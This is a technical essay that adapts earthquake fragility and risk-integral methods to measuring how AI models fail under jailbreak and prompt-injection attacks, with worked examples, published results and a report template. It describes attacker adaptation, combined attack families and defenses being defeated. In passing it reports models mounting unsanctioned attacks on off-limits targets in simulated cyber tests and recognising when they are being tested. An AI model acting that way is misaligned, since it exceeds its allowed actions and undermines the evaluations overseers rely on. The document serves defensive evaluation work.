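1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰⁰ = 85%

Without the update, it would be more than 99.99%. Pooling attempts from before and after an update gives a p that describes neither version of the system, so testers should record the version with every attempt and fit each version separately.

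## From a curve to expected failures when attackers can choose

The expected number of failures depends on both the fragility curve and how often the system is exposed to each intensity. A sturdy building beside an active fault may be more likely to collapse within 50 years than a weak building in a quiet region. Engineers therefore combine the fragility curve with a hazard curve, which gives how many times per year the shaking at a site exceeds each intensity. Cornell (1968), in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, introduced a method for calculating a site's hazard from all the earthquake sources around it and their average activity.

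### The risk integral

Let λ(x) be the hazard curve, the number of events per year with an intensity above x. (This λ is a rate, unrelated to the λ that sets a curve's upper plateau.) The expected number of failures per year is

λ = ∫ P(failure | x) |dλ(x)|

The term |dλ(x)| is the yearly number of events in a thin slice of intensities around x. Multiplying it by the probability of failure gives the expected failures from that slice, and the integral adds up all the slices. The absolute value bars remove the minus sign that arises because the hazard curve falls as x rises.

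The integral has a simple solution if the hazard curve is a power law:

λ(x) = k₀ x^(−k)

Here k₀ is the yearly number of events above an intensity of 1, and k sets how quickly stronger events become rarer. If k is 2, doubling the intensity makes events a quarter as common.

Hadjian, in *Extension of Seismic Zonation Maps for Design at Any Preselected Failure Probability*, gives a derivation that starts from the building's capacity:

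1. A building with a known capacity c fails whenever the shaking exceeds c, which happens k₀c^(−k) times a year.
2. Under the lognormal assumption, ln c = ln θ + βZ, where Z follows the standard bell curve. Therefore c^(−k) = θ^(−k) e^(−kβZ).
3. The average of e^(−kβZ) over the bell curve is e^(k²β²/2).

Putting these together gives

λ = k₀ θ^(−k) e^(k²β²/2)

The first part, k₀θ^(−k), is how often the shaking exceeds the median capacity. The exponential is the factor by which dispersion raises the failure rate. Dispersion raises the rate because weak events are much more common than strong ones, so it adds more failures below the median than it prevents above it.

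The formula can be checked against an example from Baker, with θ = 1, β = 0.4, k = 2 and k₀ = 0.0002. The exponential term is e^0.32, or 1.38, so the building collapses at a rate of 0.000275 per year, about once in 3,600 years. If collapses occur independently at a constant rate, the probability of at least one in 50 years is 1 − e^(−50 × 0.000275), or 1.37%, compared with Baker's 1.3%. For a steeper hazard curve, with k = 3 and k₀ = 0.00012, the formula and Baker both give 1.2%.

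### Ten thousand adversarial sessions a month

The same formula applies to the fitted conversation example, which had a median capacity of 9.1 turns and a dispersion of 0.82. Suppose users start 10,000 adversarial sessions a month that are longer than one turn, and k is 2. Then 2,500 sessions are longer than two turns and 100 are longer than ten. The expected number of failures per month is

λ = 10,000 × 9.1^(−2) × e^(2² × 0.82² / 2) = 10,000 × 0.0121 × 3.84 ≈ 463

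Only 121 sessions a month are longer than the median capacity of 9.1 turns. Someone who treated that median as a hard limit, below which the model never fails, would therefore expect about a quarter of the true number of failures.

To find which sessions cause the failures, engineers split the integral by intensity, a step they call deaggregation. For a power-law hazard and a lognormal curve, the share of failures that comes from intensities below x is

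share(x) = Φ(z + kβ) − Φ(z) · λ(x)/λ, where z = ln(x/θ)/β

At the median, z is 0 and the share is Φ(1.64) − 0.5 × 121/463, or 82%. The table gives the rest of the breakdown.

| Length in turns | Sessions a month | Expected failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | none | 32 | 7% |
| 1 to 2 | 7,500 | 80 | 17% |
| 2 to 4 | 1,875 | 130 | 28% |
| 4 to 9.1 | 504 | 136 | 29% |
| 9.1 to 16 | 82 | 50 | 11% |
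| Over 16 | 39 | 34 | 7% |

About a quarter of the failures come from below two turns, the lowest level tested, where the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. When the integral starts at one turn, the lognormal curve gives 431 failures, while the log-logistic and Weibull curves that fitted the same data give about 535 and 620.

Short sessions contribute so much because the curve is flat. Baker's building has a steeper curve, with a dispersion of 0.4, and when k = 2 only 42% of its collapses come from below the median. The next table shows how the results for the conversations change with k and β. The β values 0.63 and 1.01 are the ends of its 95% confidence interval.

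| k | β | Expected failures a month | Share below the median | Share below 2 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 463 | 82% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1,538 | 44% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 274 | 97% | 58% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 267 | 67% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.01 | 929 | 91% | 52% |

With k₀ fixed, a larger k means fewer long sessions, so the total falls and short sessions account for a larger share of it. The uncertainty in β alone changes the total by a factor of 3.5, even with 240 conversations in the fit. Hadjian also found that, for buildings designed to the 1997 US provisions, raising the dispersion from 0.2 to 0.6 reduced the average time between failures from about 900 years to about 100.

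### When the hazard curve is not a power law

The 32 failures from sessions shorter than one turn are impossible. They appear because the power law continues below one turn, where it predicts ever more sessions. Real hazard curves differ from a power law in other ways too. Earthquake hazard curves usually bend downwards on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line, so an engineer who fits the line at the median capacity overestimates how often weaker shaking occurs.

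Bradley and Dhakal, in *Error Estimation of Closed-Form Solution for Annual Rate of Structural Collapse*, measured the formula's error using a hazard curve for Christchurch, New Zealand. They tested four cases, combining dispersions of 0.3 and 0.5 with two median capacities. The errors were 16%, 60% and 77% in three cases, and in the fourth the formula's answer was about seven times the correct one. The error grew with both the dispersion and the bend in the hazard curve. Since numerical integration is simple and efficient, they doubt that designers should rely on the formula at all.

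Testers with usage logs can also skip the formula and multiply the number of sessions of each length by the probability of failure at that length, then add the results. In the example, this gives about 680 failures instead of 463. The formula gives a lower total because it spreads 7,500 sessions over lengths between one and two turns, where the curve is lower than at two. Conversations have whole numbers of turns, so these sessions all have exactly two turns, where the model fails 3.2% of the time. The formula is useful for seeing how θ, β and k affect the total, but the sum is better for forecasting.

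### How attackers respond to a defense

Reinforcing a building doesn't change how often earthquakes happen, so engineers can estimate the hazard and the fragility separately. But attackers' choices of method and effort depend on the defense. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes the same problem in counterterrorism. The probability of an attack changes as the defender protects targets, so analysts can't multiply it by a separately estimated vulnerability. They overstate the benefit of a defense if they ignore attackers who switch to another target or method, and understate it if they ignore attackers whom the defense deters.

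Suppose half of 10,000 monthly sessions use templates, which succeed 10% of the time, and half use rewriting by another model, which succeeds 4% of the time. The model fails 700 times a month. The developer then patches the model so that templates succeed only 1% of the time. With the same mix of attacks, failures would fall to 250. If all the template users switched to rewriting, there would be 400 failures, and if they all gave up, there would be 200.

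A hazard curve taken from logs has a related flaw. Attackers often stop once they succeed, so the logs record how long a session lasted, not how long the attacker was prepared to continue. If every attacker in the fitted example were prepared to continue for 16 turns, the average session would last only about 10. A more robust model would produce longer sessions from the same attackers, and the developer might conclude that attackers had become more determined. The fragility curve came from conversations with a length fixed in advance, so the hazard curve needs to use the number of turns attackers were prepared to continue, which providers can only infer.

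#### The worst curve over known attack families

Since attackers can choose their method, a cautious estimate uses the highest failure rate among the attack families at each intensity:

P_worst(x) = max over families f of P_f(x)

The family with the highest rate can change along the curve. For the two attacks that He and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B, the worst-case curve follows branching search up to about 25 calls and random variation after that.

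An attacker who combines methods can do better than this curve. With 100 calls, an attacker could use 50 for each of the two attacks. By the fitted curves, branching search succeeds on 87% of requests at 50 calls and random variation on 90%. If their successes were independent, at least one would work on 99% of requests, compared with 96% for random variation given all 100 calls. But the two attacks probably tend to fail on the same requests, so the combined rate would be lower, perhaps below 96%. Testers can measure it by running the combination as a separate attack family.

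The worst-case curve also doesn't cover attacks that nobody has tried yet. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

The worst-case curve may be too pessimistic for a forecast, because many attackers don't know the best method or can't use it. A developer could calculate the expected failures twice, once with the observed mix of attacks and once with the worst-case curve. If the two totals are close, the choice of attack matters little. If the worst-case total is much higher, failures could rise sharply once the best attack becomes widely known.

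#### Choosing a defense without knowing the attacker's choice

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that a defender can make poor decisions even with accurate probabilities, because attackers may learn more before they act. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success, attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one attack to 100,000 or the deaths from both to 200,000.

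If the attacker can't learn anything more, B is the better choice, and the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. The attacker then uses B if it would work, which has a 60% probability, and falls back on A otherwise. Defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives:

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Defending against both saves 576,000:

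0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Attackers of language models can often do such research, for instance on a downloaded model or a spare account.

When the defender doesn't know what the attacker will learn, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defense with the smallest expected loss in the worst plausible case. In the template example, suppose the developer could instead reduce the success rate of both families to 3%. This would leave 300 failures a month whatever the attackers chose. Patching templates alone would leave 250 with an even mix of attacks, but 400 if the attackers all switched to rewriting. A developer who expects them to switch should therefore prefer the broader defense.

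Brown and Cox also describe how a defender's ranking of the most likely attacks can become wrong once an attacker learns it, because the attacker may then avoid those attacks. This complicates publication, since publishing a curve for each attack family could change how often attackers use each family.

The National Research Council reports that experts disagree about how widely this criticism applies. Some still accept probabilistic methods when the attack scenario is narrow enough, while others want to replace them with game theory, which models each side's choices as responses to the other's. The council says game-theoretic methods are not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity. It recommends that the department explore alternatives to fixed attack probabilities, including models that update those probabilities as attackers respond.

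### Linking an attacker's effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a hypothetical one for an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. This safety case uses an integral much like the engineers', with the attacker's time as the intensity measure.

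The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests, then pays a red team to get the assistant to answer them. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards. The red team can choose any method, use the internet and work through the requests in any order. This partly solves the problem that attackers can choose their methods, because the curves reflect the best methods that skilled and motivated people could find rather than a fixed list of attacks.

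Red team members keep their accounts when they would have been banned, since constant bans would slow the test. Instead, the developer adds time to their scores for each ban. A separate team estimates how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

The risk calculation then needs four quantities:

- a, the expected number of serious misuse attempts per year, each lasting more than two weeks
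- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend
- p(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t.

The expected yearly damage is

R = a D ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The curve p(t) acts as the fragility curve, and a·f(t) gives the number of attempts at each level of effort. Safeguards shift p(t) to the right, because an attacker needs the original working time plus the time spent evading safeguards. If an attacker makes Q requests per unit of time and needs E(r) to evade safeguards for r requests, then

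p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

Suppose attackers make 50 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the attacker works long enough and no chance otherwise.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers willing to spend that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 4% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 | 20% | 1.0 |
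| Assistant with safeguards | 150 | 8% | 0.4 |

The safeguards add 50 days, which cuts the expected successes from 1.0 to 0.4 a year. The safety case depends on uplift, the increase over a world without the assistant. Uplift falls from 0.8 to 0.2 successes a year, or from 0.8D to 0.2D when multiplied by the damage D. The safeguards only need to take up more time than most attackers are willing to spend.

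#### Keeping the estimate valid after release

More people can look for weaknesses after release, and one of them may publish a jailbreak that works on everything. The example developer therefore releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below a set threshold, and keeps the red team working after release. If the risk is heading above the threshold, the developer fixes the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

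Clymer and colleagues test the one-month rule by simulating the sudden failure of all safeguards. With their example values, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because a misuse attempt is slow and attackers who had only just begun need time to catch up. One month is an arbitrary choice and would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause within a few days of getting answers. They also consider their method hard to justify when a few requests are enough to cause harm.

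The model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so stronger safeguards can make attackers fail or run out of patience but can't deter anyone from trying, and weak safeguards can't attract more people. If an assistant known to be easy to misuse drew 100 attempts a year instead of 50, the 1.0 in the table would become 2.0. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects the risk only by saving time.

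Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The red team can measure the evasion times, but the number of attempts and the attackers' patience come from surveys of experts. Those estimates multiply the result, so a precise evasion curve can't make up for a poor guess at how many people will try. Cautious estimates make underestimating the risk less likely, but they may lead the developer to restrict a product that was safe enough.

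### What usage data reveal about the hazard

Public data on how often people attack language models are old and incomplete. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 models from 2023. Most of the conversations came from a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers searched 1.5 million user messages for typical jailbreak phrases and found them in 0.43%. Correcting for false alarms lowered the estimate to 0.35%, or about 5,300 messages.

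These figures can't replace a hazard curve. People on a comparison site often test a model's limits, and Zeng and colleagues warn against treating the rates as typical of deployed systems. Phrase matching also misses jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Most importantly, the share of messages doesn't show how much effort each attacker was willing to make, so it could help estimate k₀ but not k.

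About two thirds of the flagged jailbreak messages repeated the text of an earlier one, and a single template appeared 191 times. Many of these users were evidently copying attacks rather than designing them for the model. A forecast with a fixed hazard is more reasonable for such users, at least until a new template spreads. But copying makes failures cluster, since a template that works for one person will probably work for many. The integral still gives the correct average number of failures if its inputs are right, but the formula that converts a rate into the probability of at least one failure does not hold, because it assumes that failures are independent.

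In the same data, the hazard appears to depend on the model. An automated filter for harassment and hate flagged 0.54% of conversations with the least affected model, Anthropic's Claude 1, and 7.21% with the most affected, a small open model named FastChat-T5. In a sample, most of what the filter caught was requests for toxic content, not abuse of the model. The flag rate for users' first messages varied 36-fold between models, or 15-fold without duplicates, while the rate for messages after a response varied only 7-fold. Nothing the model wrote in the conversation could have provoked the first message, so Zeng and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the kind of user each model attracts.

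Models with more safety training generally received fewer such messages, though with exceptions. A developer who combined a new model's fragility curve with the hazard measured on a model with less safety training might therefore expect too many attacks, or too few if the hazard came from a model with more safety training. The data can't separate users who chose a model because it was permissive from those who adapted their messages to the model they were using.

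Providers have better information in their own logs, but they need to link accounts, estimate planned effort and account for attacks that their filters missed. They should also update the hazard after each change to the safeguards. Even then, attackers who have moved to a competitor will not appear in the logs.

### Accidental failures in ordinary use

The engineering integral works much better when nobody is trying to cause the failure. People who ask an agent to book travel or correct a spreadsheet don't choose tasks because the model handles them badly, and a faulty tool doesn't get worse when the developer improves the model. Companies can measure such conditions in their logs and combine them with a fragility curve.

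Suppose an agent sometimes breaks a rule when its tools return errors. In this invented example, it handles a million tasks a month:

| Tool calls that fail | Share of tasks | Agent's failure rate | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.1% | 900 |
| 5% | 9% | 0.4% | 360 |
| 20% | 1% | 2.0% | 200 |

The expected total is 1,460. If an outage raised the share of tasks in the last row to 10% and lowered the share in the first row to 81%, the total would be 3,170. The company could calculate this without testing the agent again, because the outage changes the hazard but not the fragility curve. It could not calculate this from only an average failure rate for ordinary months.

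A developer can also estimate the integral without a formula for either curve, by testing a model on a sample of real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off at a certain point and have the new model write the next response. Common situations appear in the sample more often than rare ones, so the share of bad responses is already weighted by how often each situation occurs.

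OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares such forecasts with the rates observed after release. The company tracked 20 kinds of undesired behavior across several GPT-5-series models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 in advance and made the others retrospectively. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were around ten times larger. For behaviors whose rates changed substantially, the forecasts were more accurate than those from OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts.

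GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic, while it identified traditional tests almost every time. A forecast from replayed traffic is therefore less likely to be too low as a result of the model detecting the test.

OpenAI notes in a companion article that outside evaluators usually can't see private conversations. When the company used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to detect a large change in a failure rate, but not a small one.

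Ordinary users can change their behavior too. They may give a more capable model harder tasks or use it with new tools, which shifts the hazard without any hostile intent. OpenAI found that imperfect simulation caused more of its largest errors than changes in users' prompts did, and that using recent conversations reduced the effect of those changes.

Replayed traffic is of little use for very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so developers still need tests that deliberately create the dangerous conditions. The integral also doesn't work for a model that waits for a good opportunity to misbehave, because the model would be choosing when to fail, as an attacker does.

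## Comparing systems, setting limits and writing the report

To decide whether a design is safe enough, engineers choose an intensity, the highest probability of failure they will accept at that intensity, and how sure they need to be that the design meets this limit. AI developers have to make the same choices, preferably before they see the results, if they want a fragility curve to help them decide whether to release a model.

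### The 10% limit for buildings

The best-known limit on the probability of collapse comes from FEMA P-695, a method that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published in 2009. The limit applies to the maximum considered earthquake, the strongest shaking that designers plan for under the building code. ideCAD's *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST*, a help page for structural design software, gives the limit as 10% for Risk Category II, which covers most ordinary buildings.

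On a lognormal curve, a failure probability of 10% lies 1.28 standard deviations below the median. A building therefore passes if

θ ≥ x_max · e^(1.28β)

where x_max is the intensity of the maximum considered earthquake. With a dispersion of 0.4, the median capacity must be at least 1.67 times x_max. With a dispersion of 0.82, it must be 2.86 times x_max, so a flatter curve needs a larger margin.

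The 10% limit is a judgment about acceptable risk. ideCAD describes similar targets in the US building standard ASCE 7 as notional values that express the code committee's intent and haven't been validated by experience or in-depth analysis. *Evaluation of the FEMA P-695 Methodology for Quantification of Building Seismic Performance* (Kircher, Deierlein and colleagues, 2010) tested the method on structural systems that were already approved. It confirmed that the method works, with certain exceptions, and found that these systems generally provide the intended safety against collapse. NIST describes the method as the best currently available for establishing the collapse probability of a structural system. But FEMA cites recent studies of very high-seismic regions, where buildings may miss the performance criteria even if they comply with the national codes.

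The model in the conversation example has a median capacity of 9.1 turns and a dispersion of 0.82, so its failure rate reaches 10% at about 3.2 turns. Whether that is good enough depends on the longest attack the developer decides to plan for, and AI has no agreed equivalent of the maximum considered earthquake. One option is the length that only 1% of adversarial sessions exceed, which was ten turns in the earlier hazard example. The model fails in 55% of ten-turn conversations, far above the 10% limit. To pass with the same dispersion, it would need a median capacity of about 29 turns.

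The estimate of 3.2 turns is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 4.1. A cautious rule compares the limit with a 95% upper bound on the failure rate instead of with the estimate itself:

| Turns | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper bound | Meets a 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2% | 6.7% | Yes |
| 3 | 8.8% | 13.9% | Not shown |
| 4 | 15.8% | 21.6% | No |

Even the result at two turns depends on the lognormal shape. The model failed in 2 of the 60 two-turn conversations, and those trials alone give an upper bound of 10.1%, slightly above the limit. The curve's upper bound is lower because it also uses the results from longer conversations. If the tester ran another 60 two-turn conversations and again saw two failures, the upper bound from the two-turn trials alone would fall to about 7.5%, and the model would pass without the curve.

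FEMA P-695 assesses classes of buildings, and a class can meet its limit even if one member is weak. Pooling different kinds of harm in AI tests causes the same problem. In the earlier mixture of two categories with median capacities of 4 and 20 turns, the pooled failure rate reaches 10% at 2.9 turns, when the weaker category already fails 20% of the time. A developer can avoid overlooking a weak category by setting a limit for each category as well as for the total, with stricter limits for weapons than for harms such as invoice fraud.

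### High confidence of low probability of failure

Nuclear engineers use a stricter criterion called the "high confidence of low probability of failure" (HCLPF) capacity. It is the intensity at which they are 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 5%. The 95% reflects lack of knowledge, and the 5% reflects randomness. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects analysts to account for uncertainty both when they calculate risks and when they interpret the results for a decision.

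The calculation starts from the two dispersions that Kennedy and colleagues separated, β_R for randomness and β_U for lack of knowledge. Engineers first lower the median capacity to a value that they are 95% confident the true median exceeds, which is θe^(−1.645β_U). They then move down the curve from that lower median to the point where 5% of cases fail, which multiplies the result by e^(−1.645β_R). Together,

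HCLPF = θ e^(−1.645(β_R + β_U))

A common shortcut combines the two dispersions into one, √(β_R² + β_U²), and takes the intensity at which the combined curve gives a 1% probability of failure. The two methods agree when the dispersions are equal, so if β_R and β_U are both 0.3, each gives 37% of the median capacity. The shortcut gives a lower capacity when one dispersion is much larger than the other.

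Randomness accounts for most of the uncertainty in the conversation example. The fitted β of 0.82 reflects differences between requests, attacks and sampled responses, while the standard error of ln θ, which represents lack of knowledge, is only 0.084. The formula gives an HCLPF capacity of 2.1 turns, but it treats β as known. Including the uncertainty in β lowers the capacity to 1.7 turns. The shortcut gives about 1.35 turns, or slightly less if it includes the sampling error.

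Developers should not certify the model at 1.35 turns, because the shortest conversations in the test had two turns. The next table shows how much this figure changes under the two other curve shapes that fitted the data.

| Shape of curve | 10% failure | 1% failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 3.2 turns | 1.35 turns |
| Log-logistic | 3.0 turns | 0.91 turns |
| Weibull | 2.9 turns | 0.61 turns |

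The three shapes give nearly the same 10% point, which lies within the tested range, but their 1% points differ by a factor of more than two. Two of the shapes put the 1% point below one turn. A conversation can't be that short, so if either of those shapes is right, the model fails more than 1% of the time at every possible length.

To support a 1% claim, the tester has to run one-turn conversations. About 300 without a failure would give 95% confidence. But if the true failure rate is 0.35%, as the lognormal curve predicts, the model has only a 35% chance of passing that test. Allowing up to four failures in 1,000 conversations gives the same confidence and raises the model's chance of passing to about 73%.

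More trials can't reduce β_R, but better records can, because some apparent randomness comes from differences that the tester didn't separate, such as the kind of harm. The tester's lack of knowledge also goes beyond sampling error. A different attacking model might shift the median capacity, and the tester can't learn that from 240 conversations with one attacker. If the tester set β_U to 0.3 to allow for untested attackers, the formula would give an HCLPF capacity of 1.4 turns instead of 2.1. That 0.3 would be expert judgment, so the report should state it separately from the measured error.

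Engineers sometimes treat the capacity of the weakest component as the capacity of the whole system, which overstates the system's safety if several components are about equally weak. Similarly, a model that just meets a 1% failure limit for each of three independent attack families fails about 3% of the time against an attacker who uses all three.

### Comparing two systems

A fair comparison of two models uses the same failure criterion, requests, attack families and intensity levels for both. The tester should use the same judge version, correct for the judge's errors separately for each model, and avoid attacks developed against only one of them.

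Using the same requests makes the comparison more precise, since the tester can look at the requests on which the two models differ. Let b be the number of requests on which only the second model fails, c the number on which only the first fails, and n the number of shared requests. The difference in failure rates is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose the tester runs a second model on the same 240 requests as the first, at the same lengths:

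| Turns | First model fails | Second model fails | Only first fails | Only second fails | Second minus first, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 0 | 6 | +10 points (+2 to +18) |
| 4 | 9 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 2 | 7 | +8 points (−1 to +18) |
| 8 | 27 of 60 | 25 of 60 | 8 | 6 | −3 points (−16 to +9) |
| 16 | 45 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 12 | 3 | −15 points (−27 to −3) |

Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap would miss the difference between them at two turns. The 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 1% to 11% for the first model and 7% to 24% for the second. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference in failure rates excludes zero.

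A lognormal fit gives the second model a median capacity of about 11 turns and a dispersion of about 1.5. The first model's median is 9.1, so ranking by median capacity would put the second model ahead even though it fails four times as often as the first in two-turn conversations. The curves cross at about seven turns. In the earlier hazard example, 7,500 of the 10,000 monthly sessions had two turns. At the observed rates, those sessions would produce about 1,000 failures with the second model and 250 with the first.

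The evidence for a crossing is weaker than the table suggests, because the 95% confidence level applies to each interval separately. To cover all four differences at once with 95% confidence, the tester should multiply each standard error by about 2.5 instead of 1.96. The interval at two turns then still excludes zero, but the one at 16 turns runs from −30 to just above zero. The tester can say that the second model is weaker in short conversations, but not yet that it is stronger in long ones. Testing twice as many requests would establish both if the proportions of failures stayed the same.

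If one model's curve is lower at every tested intensity, and the uncertainty band on the difference excludes zero throughout, the tester can rank the models for that attack family and range. Otherwise, the report should state which model is safer at which intensities. A developer who needs to pick one model overall has to choose a hazard curve and compare the models' expected failures under it.

### What developers and institutes publish

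Developers already publish some results by number of attempts, but they usually omit some of the information needed to fit or check a curve. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card includes a plot of multi-turn jailbreaks, but the accompanying text gives neither the rates nor the number of attacks.

The same system card includes results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Gray Swan, a company that develops such tests, used 1,810 attacks selected from its contests earlier in 2026. The estimated probability of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A chart also shows the results for one and ten attempts. Astra had its safeguards on in this test but not in the jailbreak test, so the two sets of results are for differently protected systems. The attacks predate Astra's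 release, so the results don't show how well the model would resist attacks designed specifically for it.

OpenAI reports that the defender's success rate per query in its own injection tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a large improvement. But if every query had an independent 0.21% chance of failure, an attacker with 1,000 queries would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The real figure could be much lower if the failures come from a few vulnerable scenarios.

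Another multi-turn jailbreak test, in OpenAI's October system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), is easier to interpret. Bao (2026) notes in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn that both new models resisted attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget tested. Their ranking above GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't depend on the choice of budget within that range, although it could change under another attack family.

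Anthropic broke down its results for Claude Opus 4.6 in more detail in February 2026, giving separate rates for different numbers of attempts, working environments and safeguard settings. The technology news site VentureBeat reports these prompt-injection results for an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on:

| Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
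|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | not given in the article |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If 200 attempts were independent and each had a 17.8% chance of success, the overall rate would be far higher than 78.6%, so some scenarios are probably much harder to attack than others. A lognormal curve through the two points measured without safeguards has a median capacity of about 17 attempts and a dispersion of about 3.1, but checking its shape would require results at intermediate numbers of attempts.

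In a constrained coding environment, the same kind of attack never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. If those attempts were independent and used one scenario, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 1.5%. Someone who saw only the coding result would have no reason to expect the 78.6%, so a report needs to name the environment as well as the model.

Two tests rank the same pair of OpenAI models in opposite orders. OpenAI gave the models very difficult cybersecurity problems and planted easier, off-limits targets in the testing system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those targets in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, describes simulated cybersecurity evaluations in which Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often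 than Sol. Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards. They offered different opportunities to misbehave, and neither result is a curve over graded pressure or temptation, so the two can't be placed on a common axis. OpenAI warns that its result of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in other settings.

A model's name does not fully identify what a tester measured, because the same model can run with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one underlying model released with two levels of safeguards. Safeguards can also change during testing, as they did in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that an early variant with the external classifiers off rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. After SecureBio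 reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. All the variants used the same underlying model, so a report labelled only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have shown a refusal rate of either nearly zero or 100%.

Developers should also report how often a model appeared to recognize the test and how its behavior changed when it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of that change. Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and acting on it. Without separate failure rates for transcripts with and without these signs, readers can't tell whether the published results are too low or too high.

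### A report template

The report below covers the conversation example, with an invented model name, judging procedure and dates. It gives the number of failures at every level so readers can fit another curve, combine the results with later tests or calculate a stricter bound. The bands apply to each length separately and assume that the lognormal shape is right.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Model X, version 1.0, with no external classifiers |
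| Dates of testing | December 1–4, 2026 |
| Failure criterion | The model gives usable harmful help at any point in the conversation |
| Judge | Two people read all 240 conversations and settled disagreements together |
| Requests | 240 different requests from one pool, assigned to lengths at random and used once each |
| Attack family | Conversations by one attacking model, which knew the length in advance; no restarts |
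| Horizontal axis | Number of turns, set by the tester |
| Failures at each level | 2 turns: 2 of 60; 4 turns: 9 of 60; 8 turns: 27 of 60; 16 turns: 45 of 60 |
| Fitted curve | Lognormal, by maximum likelihood |
| Median capacity θ | 9.1 turns (95% interval 7.7 to 10.7) |
| Dispersion β | 0.82 (95% interval 0.63 to 1.01) |
| 95% bands on the failure rate | 2 turns: 1–8%; 4 turns: 10–23%; 8 turns: 36–51%; 16 turns: 65–84% |
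| Other shapes that fit | Log-logistic and Weibull; 10% failure at 3.0 and 2.9 turns, compared with 3.2 for the lognormal |
| Tested range | 2 to 16 turns, with no claim outside it |
| 10% limit at 2 turns | Upper bound of 6.7% from the curve and 10.1% from the two-turn conversations alone; more trials needed |
| 1% limit | Not assessed, because the estimated capacity of 1.35 turns is below the tested range |
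| Not tested | Other attack families, repeated attempts, external safeguards, and whether the model recognized the test |
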